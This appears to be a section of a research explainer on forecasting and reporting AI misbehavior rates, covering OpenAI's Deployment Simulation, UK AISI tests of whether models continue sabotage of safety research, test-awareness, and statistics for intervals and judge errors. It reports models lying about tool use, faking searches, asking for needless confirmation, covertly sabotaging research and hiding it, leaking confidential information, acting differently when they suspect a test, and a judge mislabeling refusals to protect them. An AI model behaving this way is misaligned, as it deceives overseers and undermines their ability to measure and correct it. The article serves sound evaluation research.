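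OpenAI applies this procedure to ChatGPT under the name *Deployment Simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers pick a random user message from conversations with the current model, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies that show each behavior is the forecast of its rate in the new model. After release, the same judge measures the actual rate in real conversations.

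The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules in advance. It filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on April 20 after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the team made all its forecasts without knowing the results, though not all of them before the release.

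OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error if we assume no change |
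|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21× | 3.2× |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The forecast was much worse for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. That rate also tripled, but the simulation predicted a fall, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

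The baseline in the last column, the previous model's rate, is hard to beat. Deployment Simulation came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. OpenAI emphasizes the 11 behaviors whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation came closer on 8 of them. But the baseline assumes no change, so it is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 on those behaviors, and a tester can't know before the release which behaviors they will be.

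The simulation was more accurate than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the existing tests. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. The existing tests can predict the wrong direction because a model can improve on difficult prompts while its behavior in ordinary conversations gets worse.

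The same judge scores the simulated and the real replies, so a close match shows that the method predicts what the judge will report. If the judge misses half of the incidents in each set, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones.

### Rare and new behaviors

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

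The simulated replies can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to look for. An automated search of them would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of from that period, and it was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence that the search would find rarer misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they calculated that their audit of about 700,000 real conversations would reliably catch a new behavior only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 1 in 35,000, assuming the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more examples in the sample.

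### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also regenerate replies in its own real conversations, where the messages are right by construction. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R the real rate. Then

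F/R = (S/R) × (F/S)

The factor S/R is the error from imperfect simulation, and F/S is the error from changed prompts. If the simulation halves the rate and the old prompts double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so changed prompts can explain a factor of at most 2.5, and the simulation accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect this happened because they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected the mismatch.

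This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know what users will type next year. However, the prompt error was small when the change was from one GPT-5 model to the next, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, since people will then use it for different things. They also recommend using the most recent conversations, because rates changed a good deal over the lifetime of a single model.

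### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate because a single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' responses.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the record of the original job, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. The original record matters partly because it contains failures such as lost connections, and unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior. Another GPT-5.4 model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same job. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of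 the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

The same model served as both the simulator and the detective, so the two may share blind spots. Comparing simulated misbehavior rates with known ones is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. A new model is harder to simulate tools for, because once it departs from the original run, the record of that run is less useful to the simulator.

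### Public conversations

Because outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had three GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

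Those averages cover big differences between behaviors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a companion study of five models in which 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. For the six behaviors most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source for testing a chatbot but a poor one for testing an agent with tools and a long memory.

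### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

A tester may have to construct the history if the behavior being tested never appears in real records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes 297 scenarios in which a Claude model works as a research agent inside an AI company. None of the four models tested sabotaged the work unprompted. A judge model flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that the judge was wrong.

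The institute then had a separate model write realistic records of an agent planning and beginning to sabotage its task. The testers cut the records at various points and presented them to each tested model as its own work so far. The model could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued sabotage already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
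| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more deceptive, though UK AISI doesn't know why. When the history included thoughts of sabotage and the model carried on with the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning disagreed with its visible output in 65% of runs, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The 7% is a conditional rate, meaning the chance of sabotage given that sabotage is already under way. To turn it into a deployment rate, we need to know how often that happens. Let s be the share of sessions that start from such a history, c the rate of continuing, and u the rate of unprompted sabotage in all other sessions. Then

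deployment rate = (1 − s) × u + s × c

The test measures c, the rate of misbehavior in sessions that start from a history like the one tested, but not s, the share of sessions that start from one. If c = 7% and the AI never misbehaves in other sessions (u = 0), the overall rate is 7 in a million when s is 1 in 10,000, and 7 in 10,000 when s is 1 in 100.

The testers also chose the histories and where to cut them, and a different choice could change c. The 7% figure may also be wrong for a model that begins the sabotage itself, because whatever led it to start would probably make it more likely to continue than a model given a history that already contains the plan.

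The continuation rates are still useful for comparing models, and to companies where one model takes over another's unfinished work. UK AISI adds that models that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test missed, but nobody has established this.

Some tests create prefixes as they run. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an auditing model can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, often because the tested model refused or mentioned being in a test. One run then has several branches. If the tested model misbehaves only in the first of three branches, the run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if misbehavior in any branch counts, and one-third if the branches are averaged. The researchers report all three scores. A tester shouldn't count the branches as independent runs, because they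 share a history and each later branch exists only because of what happened in earlier ones.

### When another model wrote the history

In most of these tests, the tested model did not write the words and actions that the history attributes to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models notice this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first found harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as liking independent games more than blockbusters. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's side of the conversation, let the model continue, and asked it whether all the earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 spotted 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned unaltered text.

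The model also often returned to its real preference without identifying the insertion, doing so in 28% of trials when the inserted text was a complete earlier answer. A model can therefore resist a foreign history without recognizing it as foreign, and a tester who only looks for complaints will miss this.

In a test similar to UK AISI's of whether models continue earlier misbehavior, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it had not written the earlier messages. If models behave better because they reject the history, the continuation rate will be too low. But the 88% has no control, because the researchers could not easily get Opus 4.5 to write such histories itself. The model may deny writing anything bad, even if it did write it. In ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done even most of its own successful work.

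Models rarely point out that a reply has been replaced unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models to continue conversations containing a replaced reply, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the change unprompted.

Some of the clues are easy to remove. When the test software Inspect reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added tags that were visible only in the raw requests, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it hadn't written the messages. A tester should read the exact text that reaches the model. It also helps to include some histories that the tested model did write, to see how often it denies writing them.

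### What a cut history leaves out

Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can catch a lie in that reply but not a plan that takes 200 actions to carry out. It also omits the user's reaction. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their forecasts concern behaviors that a judge can recognize in a single reply.

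A random sample of 1,000 recorded histories will also probably miss a dangerous combination of notes and permissions that only one deployment in 10,000 contains. And a product that is only a month old has no records of a year's use.

A cut history also removes slow feedback between the model and its surroundings, because the old model shaped the surroundings that the new one inherits. In the earlier example, a bad note enters memory after 1% of sessions and raises the misbehavior rate from 0.1% to 20%. Suppose the new model writes such notes after 3% of sessions but is otherwise identical. By the start of session 50, 39% of the old model's deployments contain the note, while 78% of the new model's would. A tester who starts the new model from the old model's histories will measure a misbehavior rate of 7.8%, even if the simulation is perfect. That is about half the 15.5% rate the new model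 would have in its own deployments.

The direct way to include this feedback is to run whole deployments repeatedly, from the first session to the last. The vending-machine study, with its 20 simulated years of business, has this design. But each long deployment provides little information for the number of sessions it uses. In the worked example with the original 1% chance of a bad note, a deployment of 100 sessions has 7.4 incidents on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, because some agents acquire the note early and others never do. Twenty deployments give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for the rate per session, while 2,000 single sessions from independent histories give 0.6 points. The 2,000 sessions in the long deployments therefore give only as much precision as about 240 independent ones.

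A tester can combine the two by running a few whole deployments with the tested model, saving the state at several points, and starting many short runs from each saved state. Each short run then starts in surroundings that the model itself shaped. States from one deployment share a history, so all the short runs that start from them form one batch.

### When the model suspects a test

Realistic histories also help keep the model from realizing that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the situation as real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 5% of real sessions, the measured rate will be 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%), while the real rate is about 9.6% (0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%). Adding runs narrows the confidence interval around 1.9% but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 9.6%.

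Models easily recognize most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from every conventional test as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, examined 4,608 runs by six models on four safety tests for web-browsing agents. The models classified over half of the runs in each test as tests, and the researchers found that this awareness had a causal effect.

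Deployment Simulation does far better on this measure. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In its written reasoning, it mentioned how it might be graded or monitored in 0.12% of real conversations and at a similar rate in simulated ones. In conventional alignment tests, the figure was 62% to 76%.

This is good evidence that ordinary conversations still seem real to a model that answers them again. It doesn't establish that the same is true when testing for dangerous behavior, for two reasons. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the comparison doesn't test whether a new model would notice that an older one wrote the earlier replies. The 5.1% is also an average over mostly harmless conversations, and recognition could be much more common in the few that matter for safety. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before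 Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that tool errors and other unexpected events can make models suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulations.

Souly and colleagues separated suspicion caused by the surroundings from suspicion caused by the task. They took ordinary coding jobs from their own institute's use of Claude Code and repeated them in their test environment. Asked which of two records came from a test, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still recognize the test in sabotage scenarios run in the same environment. More realistic surroundings can't fix that, because the task itself looks like a test. But this suspicion biases the result only if the task would arouse a different amount of it in real work.

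Testers are trying to reduce that difference. *LURE* replays a long stretch of realistic, normal agent work and puts the test request at the end. Anthropic gives its auditing model real system prompts and tool definitions to copy. It also notes that Claude models often mistake harmful situations in real use for tests. Newer models may make the problem harder. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that this made its results less informative.

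Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, so a tester can't assume that the measured rate of misbehavior is a minimum. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. The tester therefore needs to find out what the model thinks the test is for, as well as whether it suspects one.

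## Reporting a behavior rate and reading one

After the last run, the tester converts the number of incidents into a rate to publish. A rate such as "5%" means little unless the reader knows how many runs it comes from and what the tester counted as an incident.

### Four intervals for the same counts

Methods for computing a confidence interval differ most when a test is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%, and both conditions are common in safety testing. The table gives the 95% intervals that four methods produce for the same results.

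| Incidents | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 11 of 20 | 33.2% to 76.8% | 34.2% to 74.2% | 31.5% to 76.9% | 34.0% to 74.3% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

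The normal approximation is the familiar plus-or-minus formula. It computes the standard error from the observed share, so a test with no incidents has a standard error of zero and a zero-width interval.

The Wilson method goes through every possible rate p and keeps those that fit the result. A rate fits if the observed share x/n lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself implies:

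|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1−p) / n )

For 0 of 20, squaring both sides and solving for p gives an upper limit of 3.84/(20 + 3.84), or 16.1%. The general solution is

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √( x(n−x)/n + 0.96 )

The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities. When x incidents are observed, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer incidents would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. For 0 of 20, solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of 16.8%. The one-sided 95% limit is lower, at 13.9%, because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

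The Bayesian interval in the table is the middle 95% of the distribution obtained by treating all rates as equally likely and then updating on the test results. When no run shows misbehavior, the interval excludes a rate of exactly zero only because it cuts 2.5% from each end of that distribution.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, compared the methods on simulated results with known true rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%, then generated 200 sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results for each rate. In the small sets, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate much less often than they should have. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much their average varies, had the same problem. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as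 they should have at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

This comparison slightly favors the Bayesian interval, because the true rates were drawn from the uniform distribution used as its prior. It also averages over all rates, whereas dangerous behaviors tend to have low ones. If the true rate is 1% and the tester makes 100 runs, about 37% of such tests will have no incidents. The normal approximation then gives an interval of 0% to 0%, so it contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it 92% of the time, slightly less than the intended 95%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 98% of the time.

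*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports newer simulations for tests with fewer than 100 results. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap. Wilson is therefore a sensible default, but Clopper-Pearson is safer when a decision depends on whether the rate could exceed a limit, because its interval excludes the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

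### Twenty runs per model

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* uses 20 runs per model and Wilson intervals. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read every transcript and assign it to a category, such as covert sabotage or compliance.

In the research-project scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, which gives an interval of about 76% to 99%. It hid the interference in 11 runs and told the team about it in the other eight. The error bars on the report's chart cover both kinds of interference, so reading them as the range for covert sabotage alone would overstate the risk.

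Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of its 20 runs (an interval of about 1% to 24%), and the other ten models never did. For each of those ten, 0 of 20 gives an interval of 0% to 16%. Pooling their 200 runs gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.9%, but that limit applies to the average of the ten rates, not to each model's rate. If nine of the models never sabotage covertly and the tenth does so in 10% of runs, the average is 1%, and the tenth model still has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without an incident.

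Pooling the runs would give a limit for each model only if all ten had the same rate, and Gemini's result in the same scenario shows how much models can differ. To claim with 95% confidence that all ten rates are below some limit, we would have to split the 5% chance of error among the models, which would raise the limit to about 23%.

### Hierarchical models

Analyzing each scenario separately wastes information if the scenarios are similar, while pooling them hides their differences. A *hierarchical model* gives each scenario its own rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, a compromise called *partial pooling*. Suppose that distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5%. A scenario with 4 incidents in 20 runs then gets an estimate of 5/40, or 12.5%, instead of 20%. A scenario with no incidents in 20 runs gets 1/40, or 2.5%,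 instead of 0%.

In practice, the software estimates the common distribution from the data. If the groups' rates are far apart, it pulls each estimate less toward the average. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework and free software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. For a test of several models in several scenarios, a simple version would be

ln( p / (1−p) ) = overall level + model effect + scenario effect

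where p is the behavior rate for one model in one scenario. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the effects can add up freely while p stays between 0 and 1.

A tester needs such a model when the results have layers, such as repeated runs within scenarios within types of misbehavior, and the question concerns more than one layer. It is especially useful when some groups have few runs. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it even for groups with fewer than 20 results, but their rule of thumb for conventional t-tests is at least 20 to 30 per group. A Wilson interval is enough for independent runs of one AI system in one scenario, because there are no groups to pool.

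UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the framework, compares two models across several subjects and gets results similar to those from t-tests, with more detail about the uncertainty. The gain was clearer on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, where agents tended to solve a task either every time or never. A beta-binomial model, which allows for such clustering, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Misbehavior may well cluster in the same way, with a few scenarios producing most of the incidents.

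Bowyer and colleagues' simulations also support modeling the layers. When results came in groups of five related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The usual correction to the standard error was not enough in small tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups.

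The three applications all measure capability, and rare misbehavior is a harder case. With only three scenarios, or with zero incidents in every scenario, the data show little about how much the rates vary, so the result depends mostly on the prior. For the ten models with no covert sabotage, a hierarchical model would probably give each one an upper limit between 2% and 16%, but the exact value would depend on the assumed shape of the common distribution. NIST points out that hierarchical models at least allow some checks of their assumptions. A tester who reports a partially pooled estimate should include the raw counts beside it.

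### Rankings and scenarios found by searching

The difference between two models' rates can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is a poor test. In the research-project scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 of 20. The Wilson intervals, 43% to 82% and 11% to 47%, overlap slightly, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two counts, gives a p-value of 0.025.

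*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. That rule is stricter than the usual 5% threshold and misses many real differences between two models. But some extra strictness is appropriate for a ranking, because twelve models form 66 pairs, and about three pairs could have p-values below 0.05 even if all the models behaved alike. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0008, and the difference between the two Claude models would not meet it.

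More runs would make the comparison more precise but would not make it fair, because Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produce misbehavior and revised them against particular models. They developed the research-project scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for much of the work on another scenario, about covering up fraud. They warn that a model's low rate may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to make that model misbehave.

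Searching can also inflate the measured rate in the chosen scenario. Suppose a tester tries 50 scenarios, each with a true rate of 10%, and runs each one five times. The worst scenario will usually show two or three incidents, a rate of 40% or 60%, by luck. Discarding the search runs and making new ones solves this problem, because the new runs will show a rate of about 10%. But if the scenarios differ in their true rates, the tester will tend to keep one with an unusually high rate, and new runs will correctly measure that high rate, which still won't represent ordinary use.

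The report's whistleblowing scenario shows how much a rate can depend on these choices. In the main example, Claude Opus 4.5 plays an assistant that works at a fictional version of Anthropic and believes the company has misreported a safety result. After its own messages to outsiders fail, it coaches a hesitant employee to raise the matter outside the company. Yet the chart for this scenario shows Opus 4.5 at 0 of 20.

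The chart counts only runs in which the model itself disclosed confidential information, because the researchers had no reliable automated way to detect coaching. They had also revised the scenario, and earlier versions with a more active employee had produced more disclosures from Opus 4.5. A reader who saw only the zero on the chart could conclude that the model was safe in this situation.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

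Lynch and colleagues state that their intervals do not include errors by the judge. Two numbers describe those errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real incidents that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct and false flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

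true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of runs. The estimated true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain about 112 real incidents, and the judge would catch about 101 of them. It would also flag about 99 of the 9,888 clean runs, so about half of its flags would be false.

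False flags make up a larger share as the true rate falls. The table uses the same judge.

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |

This judge cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero without a very large number of runs and a very accurate estimate of its specificity. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9%, and too low above that. For rare behaviors, a small improvement in specificity therefore makes the observed rate much more accurate than a large improvement in sensitivity would. If specificity rose to 99.9%, the observed rate for a true rate of 1% would be 1.0% instead of 1.9%.

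Ten models had no flagged covert sabotage in 200 runs, which is also good evidence that Lynch and colleagues' judge rarely raises false flags for this category in this scenario. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs would have an 87% chance of producing at least one false flag in 200 of them. The result doesn't show how many real cases the judge missed.

### Uncertainty about the judge

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected rate as

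variance = [ o(1−o)/n + (1−p)² × b(1−b)/m₀ + p² × a(1−a)/m₁ ] / (a + b − 1)²

where o is the observed rate in n runs, p is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ real incidents, and b is the specificity estimated from m₀ clean transcripts. Their full interval also makes small adjustments for limited data.

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 runs. People have labeled 200 other transcripts as clean and 50 as incidents, and the judge wrongly flagged two of the clean ones and caught 45 of the incidents. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 1.1%, which falls outside the Wilson interval for 20 of 1,000, 1.3% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0% to about 2.9%. Roughly 70% of the variance comes from having only 200 clean transcripts, so labeling more of them would help more than making more runs. For numbers like these, Lee and colleagues' rule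 for dividing the labeling work gives about 15 clean transcripts for every incident.

When only 20 runs are flagged, people can also read them all and remove the false flags, as the UK AI Security Institute's reviewers did in its sabotage tests. Missed incidents are harder to find. If people read 100 unflagged transcripts and find no incidents, up to about 3% of the unflagged runs could still contain them, which is more than the rate the tester is trying to measure. The tester can estimate sensitivity, the share of incidents the judge flags, more efficiently by running the judge on known incidents, provided they resemble the ones that would occur in the test.

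Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one set of labeled transcripts to correct the results for several models. Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 1% of runs, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of A's clean transcripts and 3% of B's. The observed rates are 1.9% for A and 3.9% for B. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on A gives 1.0% for A and 3.2% for B, so B appears to misbehave about three times as often. In a real test on biology questions, Fiedler found that sharing the correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

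Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error. For one judge in the biology test, the value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

Arawjo prefers *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random subset of the test's own runs, and the tester adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the human and judge labels in that subset. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more stable than the sensitivity formula. But Lee and colleagues show that it gives biased results if incidents are more or less common in the labeled set than in the test. That is a serious limitation for rare misbehavior, because at a rate of 1%, 100 randomly chosen runs contain only one incident on average. A tester who adds known incidents from elsewhere to the labeled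 set should use the sensitivity formula, which remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

The judge's error rates can also depend on what it is told its labels are for. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the prompt warned that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, but in only 3% when the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite label. They chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend, so these rates do not apply to judging in general. GPT-5.5, the judge for their charts, was wrong in 11% of calls under the first prompt.

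A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 76% of calls, mostly because it refused. An earlier limit on output length had also cut off some of Opus 4.8's answers before they reached a label, and raising the limit increased its measured error rate from 50% to 74%. The tester should therefore measure a judge's accuracy with the same prompt and settings as in the test, and report how many transcripts received no label.

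### What to disclose

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest official guidance. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* is for outside testers who run existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The table compares the guidance with what a report of a behavior rate should disclose.

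| Item | What to disclose | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Incidents and runs for each model and scenario, and the interval method | Recommends repeated trials and a measure of uncertainty |
| Scenario selection | How many scenarios the tester tried, which models they revised them against, and why they kept these | Recommends records of all revisions and separate data for the final test |
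| Reset procedure | What the tester restored between runs and how they checked it | Mentions leftover files only as a way for models to cheat |
| Settings | Model version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, safeguards and dates | Covers most of these in detail |
| Exclusions | Crashed, unlabeled and discarded runs, with the reason for each | Recommends keeping full logs and marking trial runs |
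| Judge accuracy | The definition of the behavior, the judge's prompt, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model | Recommends checking judges against human labels |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of runs and any early checks of the results | Describes registering the plan in advance as best practice, without a specific rule |
| Population | The situations the rate describes, such as one scenario or a random sample of real sessions | Recommends defining what the test measures and how it relates to real use |

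The network suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of the test items and not looking at them until all revisions are finished. A tester measuring misbehavior could do the same by writing a family of scenarios, revising the instructions and tools in some of them, and measuring the rate on the rest. The published rate would then show whether the behavior extends beyond the scenarios that the tester revised to produce it.

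The population is the easiest item to leave vague. "The model sabotages research in 55% of cases" and "the model sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, which we developed partly on this model" can describe the same result. A reader of the second version can calculate the interval and see that the rate does not apply to research in general. An interval for a wider population has to include the variation between scenarios, as in NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy.

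Public reports often lack more basic information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Records for agent benchmarks never included the plan or limits for the run. No benchmark record linked to a plan registered in advance.

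In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside tester had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures come from public databases and leaderboards, so the original reports may include some of the missing details. Most of the results also concern capability rather than behavior. Even so, a reader who relies on these databases usually can't tell whether two results came from comparable tests.

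Independent checks are also scarce. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organization, 94 contained results that differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions or runs.
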